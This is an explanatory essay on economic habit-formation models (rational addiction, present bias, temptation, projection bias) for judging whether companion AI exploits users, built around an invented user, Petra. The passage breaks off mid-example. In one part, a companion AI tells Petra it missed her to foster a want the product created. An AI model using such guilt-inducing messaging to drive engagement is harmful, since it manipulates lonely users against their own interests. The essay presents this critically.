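# Habit formation models for judging whether companion AI exploits users over time

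## What is the worry about AI companions and habit?

Companion AI is any AI system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies build apps for this purpose, such as Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to a character with its own name and manner. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also become companions when people start telling them about their day. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, also count any system that provides companionship, whatever its designer intended. Linthicum (2026), in *AI Companions*, a report on a Stanford workshop, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category".

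The worry is that people who talk to a companion AI every day may come to want it more because they have used it, an effect economists call habit formation. Many harmless activities, such as running and choral singing, work the same way, so a growing habit isn't a problem in itself. It becomes one if the company is profiting from a weakness in its users, but harmless and exploitative habits can look identical from the outside.

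### How many people use it

Estimates of how many people use AI for companionship depend heavily on what the survey asks. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) found that in February 2026, 4% of US adults said they used chatbots for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice. Three months later, *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, put "AI companion users" at 27% of adult internet users. It counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. Only a fifth of that group had turned to AI when lonely. That is about 5% of adult internet users, close to Pew's 4% for companionship in the narrow sense.

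In November 2026 Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab published a study of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness, though Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else had caused both. Fingerlakes1.com's *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) notes that in 14 of the countries the sample came from online panels that were not random samples, so the 33% is a rough guide to young people in general.

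Most of this companionship happens on general assistants. In the Elon group, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. But companionship is a small part of what people use assistants for. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Because ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, that small share still amounts to a great many conversations.

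Attachment varies a lot among these users. Of the Elon group, 31% considered their AI a friend and another 15% said it was more complicated than that. If they could no longer talk to it about personal matters, 24% would miss it a lot and 36% would not miss it at all.

### What memory and a persona add

When a chatbot has memory, the software stores details from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model when the user comes back, so the user doesn't have to explain them again. A persistent persona keeps the chatbot's name, tone and temperament the same across conversations. Some users build the persona themselves. In the Elon group, 19% had given their bot a name and 16% had customised its personality.

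These two features let each conversation build on earlier ones, so the tenth can be better than the first. A rival app, however good, lacks that history. Psychologists who study friendship have long held that people grow closer by telling each other things, and Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to AI in *How AI Companionship Develops*. They asked 110 people who already had an AI companion to talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. By the third week, participants' perceptions of the chatbot had begun to converge on their perceptions of their own companion. Newcomers might take longer, since everyone in this experiment already had experience with an AI companion.

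Human relationships also tend to have limits. Friends move away, or end a conversation because they need to sleep. Knox and colleagues point out that a relationship with an AI companion may have no natural end.

### How the companies are paid

Moore (2026) writes in *The Top 100 Gen AI Consumer Apps*, a ranking from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, that nearly all consumer AI revenue so far has come from subscriptions or usage charges. In August 2026, only 4.5% of US consumers had a personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. Some companion apps mix their sources of income. A Chinese business-news article, *7月海外AI应用市场分析* (2026), describes Dootchi, a role-play and companionship app that remembers context, shows advertisements to free users and sells tiered subscriptions.

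Advertisers pay for attention, so each extra minute of use can bring in money directly. A flat subscription brings in the same amount however long the customer talks, and longer use costs more to serve, but a customer with a strong habit is less likely to cancel.

### One user's year

The Independent's *‘I would rush home to speak to ChatGPT’* quotes a 22-year-old civil servant who began with a "one-off conversation for advice" that "then became a habit". An invented user, Petra, can represent many such people.

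Petra is 26 and works at the front desk of a dental practice. In her first week using an assistant, she asks it how to word a message to her sister and goes back the next evening to report how it went. She spends perhaps twenty minutes with it in all. By the end of the first month, she talks to it for a quarter of an hour most evenings, and it has a name. In the third month, she pays for a subscription because the free version kept forgetting things. By the sixth month, she spends fifty minutes a day talking to it, much of that in bed. After a year, she spends ninety minutes a day, has renewed her subscription, and has not missed an evening since the autumn.

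A handful of terms from economics help to describe what may have happened to her.

*Utility* is a score for how good an option is from the chooser's point of view. Nobody can observe it directly, so economists usually infer it from what people choose. That inference is reasonable for Petra's choice of toothpaste but less reliable for her late evenings.

*Discounting* means giving less weight to what comes later. At eleven at night, Petra gives full weight to the next half hour and less to tomorrow's tiredness. This isn't a mistake in itself, because someone who discounts the future at a steady rate can still carry out every plan she makes.

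*Habit stock* is a number that summarises past use. It grows with each evening Petra spends talking to her AI companion and shrinks when she stays away. In models of habit, a higher stock makes another hour of talking more attractive relative to going without.

*Temptation* is the extra pull Petra feels toward using the companion at the moment of choice, but not when she plans ahead. At breakfast she wants to be asleep by eleven, but at eleven she is on her phone. Knox and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a person who wants a cigarette now and also wants to quit smoking. Giving that person a cigarette satisfies the first want but works against the second.

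An *internality* is a cost that people impose on their later selves and don't consider when choosing, such as the one Petra bears on Tuesday morning. The word is modelled on "externality", a cost that falls on somebody else, like factory smoke drifting over the neighbours.

A *commitment device* is a tool people use to restrict their own later choices, such as a time limit they can't lift immediately. It appeals mainly to people who expect to choose badly later.

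### Three readings of the same year

Petra gets more out of an hour with her AI companion in December than she did in January, because the companion has her history and she has learned what it is good for. If she had seen her December usage figures in January, she would have been surprised but content. Her habit stock has risen, and this has made the hours more valuable to her. The company profits from this as a piano teacher profits from a pupil who keeps coming back.

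**Petra cannot keep her plan.** Every morning she means to stop at thirty minutes, and every night she continues to ninety. Her past use (the habit stock) has strengthened the temptation, and the lost sleep is an internality, a harm to herself that she doesn't fully consider when she continues. On this reading, a commitment device such as a time limit would help her, and she might pay for one. But she might also refuse it if she believes each morning that tonight will be different, so a refusal would not prove that she has no problem.

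**A want that the product created.** Petra plans to spend ninety minutes with her companion each evening, keeps to that, and has no regrets in the morning. But whenever she skipped an evening in the spring, the companion told her it had missed her, and evenings without it now feel lacking, which they never did before. Using the product has changed what she wants, which is called a preference shift. Something similar happens to real users, and Knox and colleagues quote Replika users who felt guilty about "abandoning" a companion by deleting their account or leaving it idle. A time limit would not help, because Petra already keeps to her plan. It is hard to decide whether to trust her judgement in December, when she defends these evenings, or in January, when she would have found them rather sad.

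The line between a grown taste and a created want is blurry. Human friends also create a want for their company, and few people would call that a defect in friendship. How the want arose seems to matter, and so does whether Petra gets anything from satisfying it beyond relief from the want itself. A real user could also fit more than one description. For example, a grown taste might explain forty minutes of daily use, and a broken plan might explain the rest.

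### Why usage figures cannot settle it

The company's records show that Petra's use rose from almost nothing to ninety minutes a day, that she returned more often, and that she renewed. All three readings predict this pattern, but so do explanations that have little to do with habit, such as improvements to the model during the year, a long winter, or her closest friend moving abroad. A more precise count of minutes would not help tell the readings apart. That would require facts the records don't include, such as what Petra had planned, whether she would accept a limit, how much she enjoys the talks, and how she gets on without them.

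People can use a technology without enjoying it much. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026) summarises Common Sense Media's 2026 census, which surveyed 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Nearly three-quarters of teenagers had used AI, but only 11% of those users said they enjoyed it "a lot", the widest gap between use and enjoyment for any screen medium in the survey. The institute suggests that teenagers may treat AI as a tool, or that they may feel ambivalent about their own use. The census covered AI use of every kind, so it doesn't show which explanation holds for companionship.

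Time spent is also a poor guide to how a product affects people. Zhao and colleagues paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or two weeks, assigned at random. Those who stopped for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who stopped for one day, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. The drop in loneliness did not detectably vary with how long people spent on AI each day, but it was larger among people who had held an account for longer. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to companionship.

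### Who needs the answer

Users are among those who care which explanation is right. A fifth of the Elon group had asked an AI whether they were using AI in a healthy or a dependent way. If Petra's taste for the companion has grown, she can stop worrying. If she keeps breaking her plans, she should look for a limit that she cannot undo at midnight. If the product created the want, neither reassurance nor a timer will resolve it, and she may learn more from a few weeks away from the product.

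Designers also need to tell these cases apart. A team that judges a new feature by time spent will count all three versions of Petra as equal successes. A firm time limit that she sets herself is a suitable remedy if she is breaking her own plan, but if the companion created her want, the team needs to change what it says, starting with the line about having missed her.

In September 2025 the FTC (2025), the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they "monetize user engagement" and how they test their chatbots for harm, especially to children. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), from Becker's Behavioral Health, reports a June 2026 Pew survey in which 39% of US adults said that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% said the opposite.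 A legal cap on daily minutes would help the Petra who cannot keep her plans, but it would take something good away from the Petra whose taste has grown. Linthicum reports that researchers, companies and campaigners at the Stanford workshop could not agree on where protecting adult users becomes paternalism.

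## Can a growing habit be a rational choice?

If Petra's taste for her companion has simply grown, and she would have approved in January, economists have a formal account of what happened. In *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, Becker and Murphy (1988) argued that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that people follow a consistent plan to get as much utility as they can over time. Their examples include heroin and cigarettes, but also work, music, television, religion and "other people". Economists still use their rational addiction model as the reference point for studying habits. The model implies that a person who fits it does not need protecting from the habit.

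### How the model works

Becker and Murphy write a person's utility at each moment as u(y, c, S). For Petra, c is the time she spends with her companion, y is everything else she consumes, and S is her habit stock, which changes by a simple rule:

rate of change of S = c − d·S

Each hour of use adds an hour to the stock, which fades continuously at a proportional rate d. (Becker and Murphy write δ for d.) Suppose d is 0.5 a month, an invented figure. If Petra stops altogether, her stock halves in about six weeks. If she talks for ninety minutes every evening, or 45 hours a month, her stock levels off at 90 hours, because the hours she adds then replace the hours that fade.

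Petra discounts later utility at a steady rate σ, so she can keep to her plans. She keeps talking until the benefit of one more hour has fallen to its *full price*, which is the market price plus the money value of any later harm the hour does her through the stock, minus that of any later good. If each hour of stock costs her 5 pence a month in tiredness, an hour tonight costs 5/(σ + d) pence in total, since the harm fades at rate d and she discounts it at rate σ. With σ at 0.005 a month (about 6% a year), that is roughly 10 pence.

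A smoker pays for every packet, but Petra pays a flat subscription, so another hour costs her no extra money. The hour's downside is almost entirely what she could have done instead that evening and how the hour affects her later, so if she misjudges the later effects, she misjudges much of the downside.

### When use today raises use tomorrow

A bigger stock can make the next hour more attractive, but it can also make that hour more costly, since a fourth short night in a row hurts more than the first. Use grows with the stock only if the gain in attraction outweighs the rise in full price. Becker and Murphy show that this happens when

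(σ + 2d)·α_cS > −α_SS

Here α_cS is how much an extra hour of stock adds to the value of another hour of use, and α_SS, which is negative, is the change in the value of extra stock as the stock grows. Dividing both sides by (σ + 2d) leaves the gain in attraction, α_cS, on the left and the rise in full price, −α_SS/(σ + 2d), on the right. The decay rate, d, counts twice because both the stock Petra already has and the hour she would add tonight fade.

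Economists call this condition *adjacent complementarity*. Use today and use tomorrow are complements, so more of one makes the other more valuable. Becker and Murphy define a person as potentially addicted to a good if using more of it now leads to using more of it later, which happens exactly when the condition holds.

Suppose an extra hour of stock adds 3 pence to the value of Petra's next hour, and −α_SS is 2 pence. With the values of σ and d above, σ + 2d is about 1, so the full price rises by about 2 pence. Her use grows because this is less than the 3 pence of added value. If −α_SS is 4 pence instead, the full price rises by about 4 pence, and she cuts back as her stock builds up, even though each hour is more tempting in itself. A very impatient person would form the habit even then. If σ were 1 a month, a cost one month away would count for little more than a third of a cost today,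 and the full price would rise by only 2 pence. This fits the common view that impatient people are more prone to harmful addictions.

### Harmful and beneficial habits

Researchers who study harmful addictions usually find two features, *reinforcement* and *tolerance*. Reinforcement is another name for habit formation, and tolerance means that the same amount satisfies less after heavy past use. Someone can want a thing more while getting less from it because the difference between having it and going without drives use. Some invented utility scores for Petra's evenings show how this works.

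| | Evening without the companion | Evening with it | Gain from using it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 10 | 14 | 4 |
| December, harmful habit | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| December, beneficial habit | 11 | 18 | 7 |

In the harmful case, Petra's evenings have become worse with the companion and much worse without it, so she uses it more. In the beneficial case, her evenings have improved and she also uses it more. Becker and Murphy's examples of beneficial addictions include jogging and religion. Adjacent complementarity doesn't depend on whether the stock of past use helps or hurts her, so usage can rise in either case.

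Under the model, patient people should be drawn to beneficial habits, whose benefits come later, and impatient people to harmful ones. It would therefore be mildly reassuring if a companion's heaviest users were unusually patient, though patient people differ from impatient ones in many other ways that could explain their heavy use.

A companion might also benefit and harm a user at once. Agarwal and Bogucka (2026), in *Frictionless Love*, analysed 248,830 posts about AI companions from seven Reddit communities. Companions in the role of coach or guardian were associated with personal growth and help with tasks, but also more often with signs of behavioural addiction, such as disrupted daily life and damaged relationships. The researchers inferred this from what people chose to post, so it can't show how common either effect is. But if one habit can bring both, its full price depends on the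 balance between them, which Petra would struggle to estimate.

### Tipping points, loneliness and quitting

Petra's use is in a *steady state* when the time she adds exactly replaces what fades. If the steady state is stable, she drifts back to it after a disturbance such as a fortnight's holiday. If it is unstable, a small push in either direction grows. Instability requires stronger complementarity than habit formation does:

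(σ + 2d)·α_cS > −α_SS + d(σ + d)·|α_cc|

The extra term contains |α_cc|, the rate at which additional hours lose their appeal when Petra packs more of them into the same period.

Becker and Murphy show that one person can have both an unstable and a stable steady state. Suppose Petra has an unstable one at a stock of 20 hours (20 minutes a day) and a stable one at 90 hours (90 minutes a day). If her stock is 15 hours, she gradually loses interest, but if it is 25, her use climbs towards 90 minutes a day. Few people in her position would stay at 20 minutes for long, so users should split into those who talk a lot and those who hardly talk at all. Becker and Murphy see this pattern in cigarette and cocaine use, and less of it in alcohol use.

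Tipping points also explain how a bad few months can start a lasting habit. Becker and Murphy mention divorce, unemployment and the death of a loved one, which can make people unhappier and the addictive good more valuable to them. For a companion AI, the obvious stressor is loneliness. Suppose Petra's closest friend moves abroad in October. All winter, the evening talks are worth more to her than usual, and her stock passes 20 hours. By April she has new friends, but her stock has reached 40 hours, which is enough for her use to rise to ninety minutes a day. Without the lonely winter, she would have lost interest by Christmas.

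This need not happen to everyone. Becker and Murphy give the example of soldiers who became addicted to drugs in Vietnam, most of whom ended their addiction after going home.

The model also explains why people often quit all at once, or "cold turkey". When complementarity is very strong, much of the value of talking tonight depends on talking again tomorrow. Once Petra has decided to give up the companion, tonight's conversation therefore loses much of its value, and a partial habit would be worse for her than a full habit or none. Deleting the app overnight is a rational choice rather than a sign of weak will, because she accepts a few painful weeks in exchange for a larger gain later.

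### Why a rational user needs no protection

In this model, Petra knows how each hour will affect her, takes those effects into account when she plans, and keeps to her plan. Her plan is therefore the best one available to her by her own standards, though she may still be unhappy. Becker and Murphy accept that many addicts are unhappy, but they argue that the unhappiness often came before the addiction, and that these people would be even unhappier if somebody took the addictive good away.

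Gruber and Köszegi, in *Is Addiction “Rational”?* (2001), point out that if addiction is rational, the best tax on a harmful good depends only on the harm that users do to others. For a companion AI, that harm might include neglect of a child, but not Petra's own tiredness. She has already taken her tiredness into account, so a regulator has no internality to correct. She would also never pay for a time limit, because she doesn't expect to make any choice that she would want to block.

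We can infer from a user's choices that a growing habit does her no harm on balance only if she has accurate information about its future effects and acts consistently, so that what she does at eleven at night is what she wanted at breakfast. Her own discount rate must also be the right standard for judging her welfare. Becker and Murphy's definition of rationality allows any degree of impatience, even ignoring the future entirely, and they ask whether someone who does that should be called rational. Telling such a person that the habit does no harm on balance offers little reassurance, because that judgment gives no weight to future harm, which is nearly all of the harm.

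### The cigarette test

A rational user and a *myopic* one, who ignores the future, should react differently to news of a future change. If the company announces in March that it will erase every companion's memory in September, a rational Petra cuts back right away, because the history she is building will soon be worth less. A myopic Petra carries on as before until September.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Cigarette Addiction* (1990), a working paper that led to a well-known 1994 article, Becker, Grossman and Murphy looked for this kind of foresight among American smokers. They used yearly cigarette sales per person in each state from 1955 to 1985 to test whether a year's sales depended on sales in both the previous year and the next. Sales in one year could be related to the next year's for many reasons, such as a slow change in fashion, so they used past and future prices to isolate the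 changes in past and future sales that prices had caused.

They found that a 10% price rise lasting one year cut smoking by 3% in that year, by about 1.5% in the year after, and by about 0.7% in the year before. A permanent 10% rise cut smoking by 4% at first and by 7.5% in the long run, as the habit built up by past smoking weakened. The drop in the year before mattered most because a myopic smoker would not respond to a price that hadn't yet changed.

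But the estimates also implied that smokers valued next year only 31% to 64% as much as this year. Becker and colleagues called these figures implausibly low and suggested that smokers' uncertainty about future prices might be the cause. Laporte, Dass and Ferguson (2017), in *Is the Rational Addiction model inherently impossible to estimate?*, suggested instead that odd discount rates may result from the model's mathematics.

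Gruber and Köszegi found more serious faults. Legislatures passed only 8 of the 160 state tax changes between 1973 and 1996 at least a year in advance, so most smokers could hardly have known next year's price. The data recorded wholesalers' sales, which can rise before a tax increase because people stock up. When Gruber and Köszegi allowed each state its own trend in smoking, the effect of next year's tax changed sign.

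Auld and Grootendorst, in *An empirical analysis of milk addiction* (2004), applied the standard test to groceries in Canada. Milk, eggs and oranges all appeared rationally addictive, and milk more so than cigarettes. Their simulations showed that the test tends to give wrong results when consumption changes slowly. Dragone and Raggi, in *Solving the Milk Addiction Paradox* (2020), defended the theory but used a different equation, which estimates current consumption from past consumption and prices, including future prices, and leaves out future consumption. On the same Canadian data, cigarettes still looked rationally addictive, but milk no longer did.

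This matters for companion AI because app use also changes slowly. Kwon, So and colleagues studied the weekly app use of thousands of smartphone owners and concluded that users of social apps look ahead, because their current use depended on both past and future use. Milk consumption shows the same pattern, so the pattern on its own is weak evidence that users look ahead.

Better tests do find foresight. Using birth records that showed how much mothers smoked, Gruber and Köszegi found that smoking fell as soon as a cigarette tax became law, before it took effect. In India, Hussam, Rabbani and colleagues (2022), in *Rational Habit Formation*, gave households soap dispensers with hidden timing sensors and told some households that monitoring would begin later. Those households washed their hands more straight away, as people would if they knew they were building a useful habit. Some evidence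 even suggests that people take the cost of quitting into account. Klick and Stratmann (2006), in *Subsidizing Addiction*, found that drinking rose in American states that required health insurers to cover addiction treatment. If the same holds for companion AI, a companion that is easy to leave might attract more use.

None of this shows that people keep to their plans. Gruber and Köszegi built a version of the model in which smokers look ahead but have self-control problems, and they could not distinguish it from Becker and Murphy's with their data. Yet their version justified a tax at least a dollar a packet higher than Becker and Murphy's did.

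### Elster's and Rogeberg's objections

The philosopher Jon Elster has long argued that the theory of rational addiction misdescribes addicts. In work including *More than Enough* (1997), a review of a book by Becker, he says that the theory's view of preferences is incoherent and that it ignores how torn many addicts are and how much they want more self-control. He doesn't regard addicts as helpless. Elster and Skog's *Getting Hooked* (1999) holds that addicts make choices and respond to incentives, but it rejects Becker's claim that rational choice explains addiction.

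Becker and Murphy compare an addict who says he wants to quit but can't to a single person who wants to marry but hasn't managed it. In their account, he will quit when he finds a method that makes the long-term benefit large enough to justify the short-term pain, and he can be expected to fail several times while he searches. This fits some of the evidence. If Petra joins a running club to make evenings without her AI companion easier, she is reducing the short-term pain of quitting, as a rational person might. The account works less well if she pays for a phone lock that only removes an option, because a consistent planner has no use for one.

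Elster's complaint about preferences is relevant if the product created Petra's want. In Becker and Murphy's model, her tastes, represented by the function u, stay the same for life. Only her stock S changes, so she has the same preferences in December as in January. The model can describe a created want, as in the harmful row of the table, but under it she has no ground for complaint if she saw the want coming.

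In *Taking Absurd Theories Seriously* (2004), the Norwegian economist Ole Rogeberg argued that the theory rests on wildly inaccurate assumptions, which its supporters justify with convenient stories, and that no evidence could refute it. Becker and Murphy's treatment of binge eating illustrates the concern that the theory is too flexible to refute. A single stock cannot produce cycles of overeating and dieting, so they add body weight as a second stock to produce them.

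Defenders reply that the theory does make predictions that could easily prove wrong, above all that people respond today to the prices they expect tomorrow, and that it assumes perfect foresight to simplify the mathematics. The tax and handwashing studies give them a good case on prediction. Rogeberg himself, with Morten Nordberg, accepted in *A defence of absurd theories in economics* (2005) that false assumptions can be a useful way to organize facts.

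But a convenient fiction can't support the conclusion about welfare. Rogeberg compares such a fiction to a theory that rubber balls try to minimise unpleasant internal pressure. The theory might predict their bounces very well, but nobody would use it to decide what is good for rubber balls. The claim that Petra's habit does her no harm on balance depends on her actually being informed and consistent, not just on her minutes rising and falling as if she were.

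### A product that changes with the user

In the basic model, the good stays fixed and only the user's stock changes. This fits cigarettes and soap, which are much the same for everyone who buys them, but a companion changes too. Part of Petra's history with it is in her head and fades when she stays away. The company keeps the rest on its servers for as long as it chooses.

The company can also act on Petra's habit directly. To allow for stressful events that happen to a person, such as a hard adolescence, Becker and Murphy add a term Z to the stock equation, so that S changes at the rate c + Z − d·S. When Petra's companion tells her that it missed her, the message may similarly raise her stock without any use on her part, but here somebody designed the event. To know the full price of an hour in January, she would have had to forecast the company's decisions as well as her own reactions.

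The model could accommodate this if she had foreseen it all, but people can only weigh effects they know about. Becker and Murphy cite an estimate that cigarette consumption per person had fallen by 34% eleven years after the US Surgeon General's 1964 report on smoking and health, and they take this as proof that smokers care about the future. It also suggests that many earlier smokers had misjudged the future harm from smoking. Companion users have much less evidence to consult than smokers did after 1964. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) notes that few studies explain empirically why users become addicted to chatbots. A friend's experience is of limited help because the friend's companion has adapted to the friend.

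By December, Petra has seen what the talks do to her sleep and her friendships, so her decision to renew is better informed than her decision to start. It is also harder to reverse, because her stock is now high and stopping would hurt. What she has learned applies to the companion as it is now, and the company can change it with its next update.

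## What changes when people cannot keep their plans or foresee their tastes?

Becker and Murphy's reassuring conclusion about Petra assumes that she keeps her plans and foresees how her tastes will change. Economists have since dropped each assumption while keeping the habit stock and most of the mathematics. In the revised models, Petra's minutes still rise, but the habit may be bad for her even though she chooses it.

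### Impatient now, patient later

Petra could keep her plans if she discounted steadily, but many people don't. In his lecture slides *Empirical evidence on quasi-hyperbolic discounting*, Laibson (2010) asks whether you would like a 15-minute massage now or a 20-minute massage in an hour. He then asks the same question with both massages delayed by a week. Anyone who chooses the short massage for today but the long one for next week will want to switch when next week comes.

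Laibson, in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), described such people with a formula now known as *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. They give full weight to utility in the current period, and the weights on later periods are

βδ, βδ², βδ³, and so on.

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, usually just below 1, which applies again with each period of delay. β also lies between 0 and 1, but it applies only once, to everything in the future. If β is 1, the formula reduces to steady discounting.

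Suppose another half hour of talk brings Petra a benefit of 10 tonight and a harm of 12 from tiredness tomorrow. Let β be 0.7, and ignore δ. At breakfast, both the talk and the tiredness lie ahead, so she multiplies both by 0.7, compares 7 with 8.4, and plans to stop at eleven. At eleven, the talk is immediate, so she multiplies only the tiredness by 0.7, compares 10 with 8.4, and carries on. The benefit and harm haven't changed since breakfast, and tomorrow at breakfast she will make the same plan again. This is *time inconsistency*, which means choosing differently in the moment than one would have chosen in advance.

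People who know this about themselves have a use for commitment devices, and Laibson credits the economist Robert Strotz with the first formal theory of them, in 1956. In his own paper on saving, Laibson compares pensions and houses to the goose that laid golden eggs, because they pay off over many years but are hard to turn into cash today, which protects their owners from their own impulses. He argues that financial innovation may make people worse off by giving them easier access to their savings. A companion AI may have a similar effect on Petra's evenings, because it doesn't need to end a conversation to sleep, as a friend would.

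### Why foresight does not prove self-control

Gruber and Köszegi modelled smokers with self-control problems by adding Laibson's discounting to Becker and Murphy's model. Their evidence that smokers look ahead came from changes in smoking between the day a state passed a cigarette tax rise and the day it took effect, when smokers could know about the higher price but weren't yet paying it. This gap lasted at least a month for 68 of the tax rises they collected. In birth records covering about four million births a year from 1989 to 1996, a coming tax rise large enough to raise prices by 10% cut new mothers' smoking by about 1.8% during the gap, or by about 1.5% when the calculation allowed each state its own trend.

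Shops might have caused the fall in smoking by raising prices early, but the price data show little sign of this. Alaska passed a 70-cent tax in May 1997, to start in October, and the price of a packet rose by 4 cents in the third quarter and 88 cents in the fourth. Publicity about a new tax might also have made women less willing to admit that they smoked. The fall depended on the size of the coming tax and not just on its announcement, which is some evidence against this explanation, but a bigger tax may also bring more publicity. New mothers may also respond differently from other smokers.

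Smokers who can't keep their plans would react in much the same way as those who can. Use today and use later are complements, so a smoker who expects to smoke less from October gets less out of a cigarette in August, whether her β is 1 or 0.9. The two kinds of smoker should respond slightly differently to price changes at different distances, but Gruber and Köszegi's estimates were too imprecise to detect the difference. Likewise, Petra may cut back in March because the company will erase her companion's memory in September, and still talk far past her bedtime every night until then.

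Other evidence suggests that many smokers are time-inconsistent. In one study that Gruber and Köszegi describe, smokers tore up a dollar bill for every cigarette above their daily limit, which would be pointless for a consistent planner. Among American high school seniors who smoked, 56% said they would not be smoking five years later, but only 31% of them had quit by then. Among those who smoked more than a packet a day, 74% of the ones who expected to quit were smoking five years later, compared with 72% of the ones who expected to continue.

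Adults very often fail to quit smoking too, and 54% of their serious attempts fail within a week. A time-consistent person might try several times to find out how hard quitting is, but Gruber and Köszegi doubt that smokers learn so slowly. They acknowledge that they have not proved time inconsistency, but they argue that economists have no better evidence for the consistency that the rational model assumes, and that the choice between the two assumptions matters a great deal for policy.

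### A harm of $30 a packet

Gruber and Köszegi estimated the harm smokers do to themselves. Smokers die 6.1 years early on average. They valued each lost year at $99,110, using standard estimates of what people will pay to reduce their risk of death. The loss comes to $30.45 a packet when spread over a lifetime's cigarettes, roughly 100 times common estimates of the harm to other people. This figure leaves out coughing, illness and every other cost of smoking apart from early death.

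A rational smoker takes into account all $30.45 of the future harm from a packet, but one with a β of 0.9 counts only nine-tenths of it. The uncounted tenth, about $3 a packet, is the internality.

The best tax is somewhat lower than that if the smoker is *sophisticated*, meaning she knows about her self-control problem. She already smokes a little less today to restrain herself tomorrow, so the tax needs to reduce her smoking by less. Gruber and Köszegi calculated a best tax of between 33 cents and $2.89 a packet, depending on how quickly the habit stock fades and how strongly it drives smoking. The lowest figures required smokers to adjust to new prices more slowly than they did in the data, so Gruber and Köszegi settled on at least a dollar. The average cigarette tax in the United States at the time was 65 cents.

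The best tax is higher for a *naive* smoker, who doesn't know she has trouble keeping to her plans, than for one who does know, because it has to correct both her impatience and her false forecast of what she will do. She may say that one more cigarette will do her no harm, and she would be right if she then stopped as she plans to.

Gruber and Köszegi also explain why companies may not solve the problem by selling products that help people control themselves. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would profit by selling a drug that blocked the pain for an evening. Petra could have the same problem if she locked herself out of one companion and a rival offered her a free trial at midnight.

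Their argument applies to companion AI more easily than their numbers do. Doctors have measured how much sooner smokers die, but nobody has a comparable figure for an hour with a companion, and for some users the later effects may be good. A tax would also need a different form. Taxing Petra's flat subscription might lead her to cancel, but it would not raise the price of the hour after eleven.

### The habit equations

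Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, wrote down a model that contains both kinds of failure, and they used it to analyse an experiment on social media. Each period, a person chooses how much to use a product, x. The habit stock, s, then changes by the rule

next period's s = ρ·(s + x)

A share ρ of the old stock and the new use survives into the next period, so a ρ near 1 means that the past fades slowly. The person's utility in each period is

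u = (η/2)·x² + ζ·x·s + φ·s + (ξ − p)·x

The first term makes each extra hour worth less than the one before, because η is negative. The second term represents the habit, so when ζ is positive, a bigger stock makes another hour more attractive. In the last term, ξ is the basic appeal of an hour and p is its price, which is zero for Petra once she has paid her subscription.

The third term, φ·s, is the effect of past use on her well-being, regardless of how much she talks tonight. If the talks have made her lose sleep and friends, φ is negative. If they have made her calmer or taught her something, it is positive. On an evening when she doesn't talk, x is zero and φ·s is the only term left. So if φ is negative, the habit makes evenings without the companion worse than they used to be, as a harmful addiction does in Becker and Murphy's model.

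In a model with **temptation**, Petra judges an evening by u when she plans ahead, but when the evening comes, she chooses as if her utility were u + γ·x, where γ is the extra pull of each hour. Allcott and colleagues chose this form over Laibson's β partly because it is simpler and suits a single tempting product. It also suits a person who saves, exercises and answers letters promptly but can't put her phone down, whereas a low β should affect all of those activities.

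The two forms also differ in whether overuse depends on delayed downsides. It does with a low β, but a positive γ can make Petra overuse her companion even if the only downside is missing a novel that she would have preferred, beforehand, to read that evening.

**Naivete** is a false belief about γ. Petra expects her future temptation to be γ̃. If γ̃ equals γ, she is fully sophisticated and predicts her lapses. If γ̃ is zero, she is fully naive and believes each morning that she will keep to her plan that night. If γ̃ is between zero and γ, she expects to overrun her plan, but by less than she actually does. The users who most underestimate their temptation are therefore the least likely to want a time limit.

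Awareness doesn't always reduce use, though. A user who expects to give in tomorrow may hold back tonight to keep her stock low, or she may decide that holding back is pointless. In *Addiction and Present-Biased Preferences*, the economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin find that awareness can raise or lower use. But they also conclude that, in realistic settings, self-control problems are a plausible cause of severely harmful addiction only when people are partly unaware of those problems.

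**Projection bias** is a mistake about the stock. Petra should value her future evenings using the stock she will have by then. With projection bias, she gives weight α to her future utility calculated with today's stock, and 1 − α to her future utility calculated with the stock she will actually have. If α is 1, she chooses as if tonight's talk will have no effect on what she wants later.

The idea comes from *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), by Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, which showed that people with this bias consume more of a habit-forming good than they had planned. In Allcott and colleagues' version, people may predict the growth of a habit quite accurately and still ignore it when they choose. For example, Petra might tell a friend that she'll be hooked on a companion app by Christmas, but not consider this when she decides to open it.

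Becker and Murphy's rational addiction is the special case in which α, γ and γ̃ are all zero. Petra then feels no temptation, expects none, and fully accounts for her future stock. Her habit, ζ, can be as strong as before.

### A worked example

Suppose Petra has full projection bias (α = 1). Her use is in hours a day, her utility is in pounds a day, and each period lasts a month. Let η = −1, ζ = 0.4, ρ = 0.5, ξ − p = 0.6 and γ = 0.3. These invented numbers are too simple to reproduce her slow first weeks with the companion, but she still reaches the same ninety minutes a day.

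Because she ignores the effect of tonight's use on her later stock, she just picks the amount that feels best now. She keeps talking until the value of another hour, including temptation, has fallen to zero:

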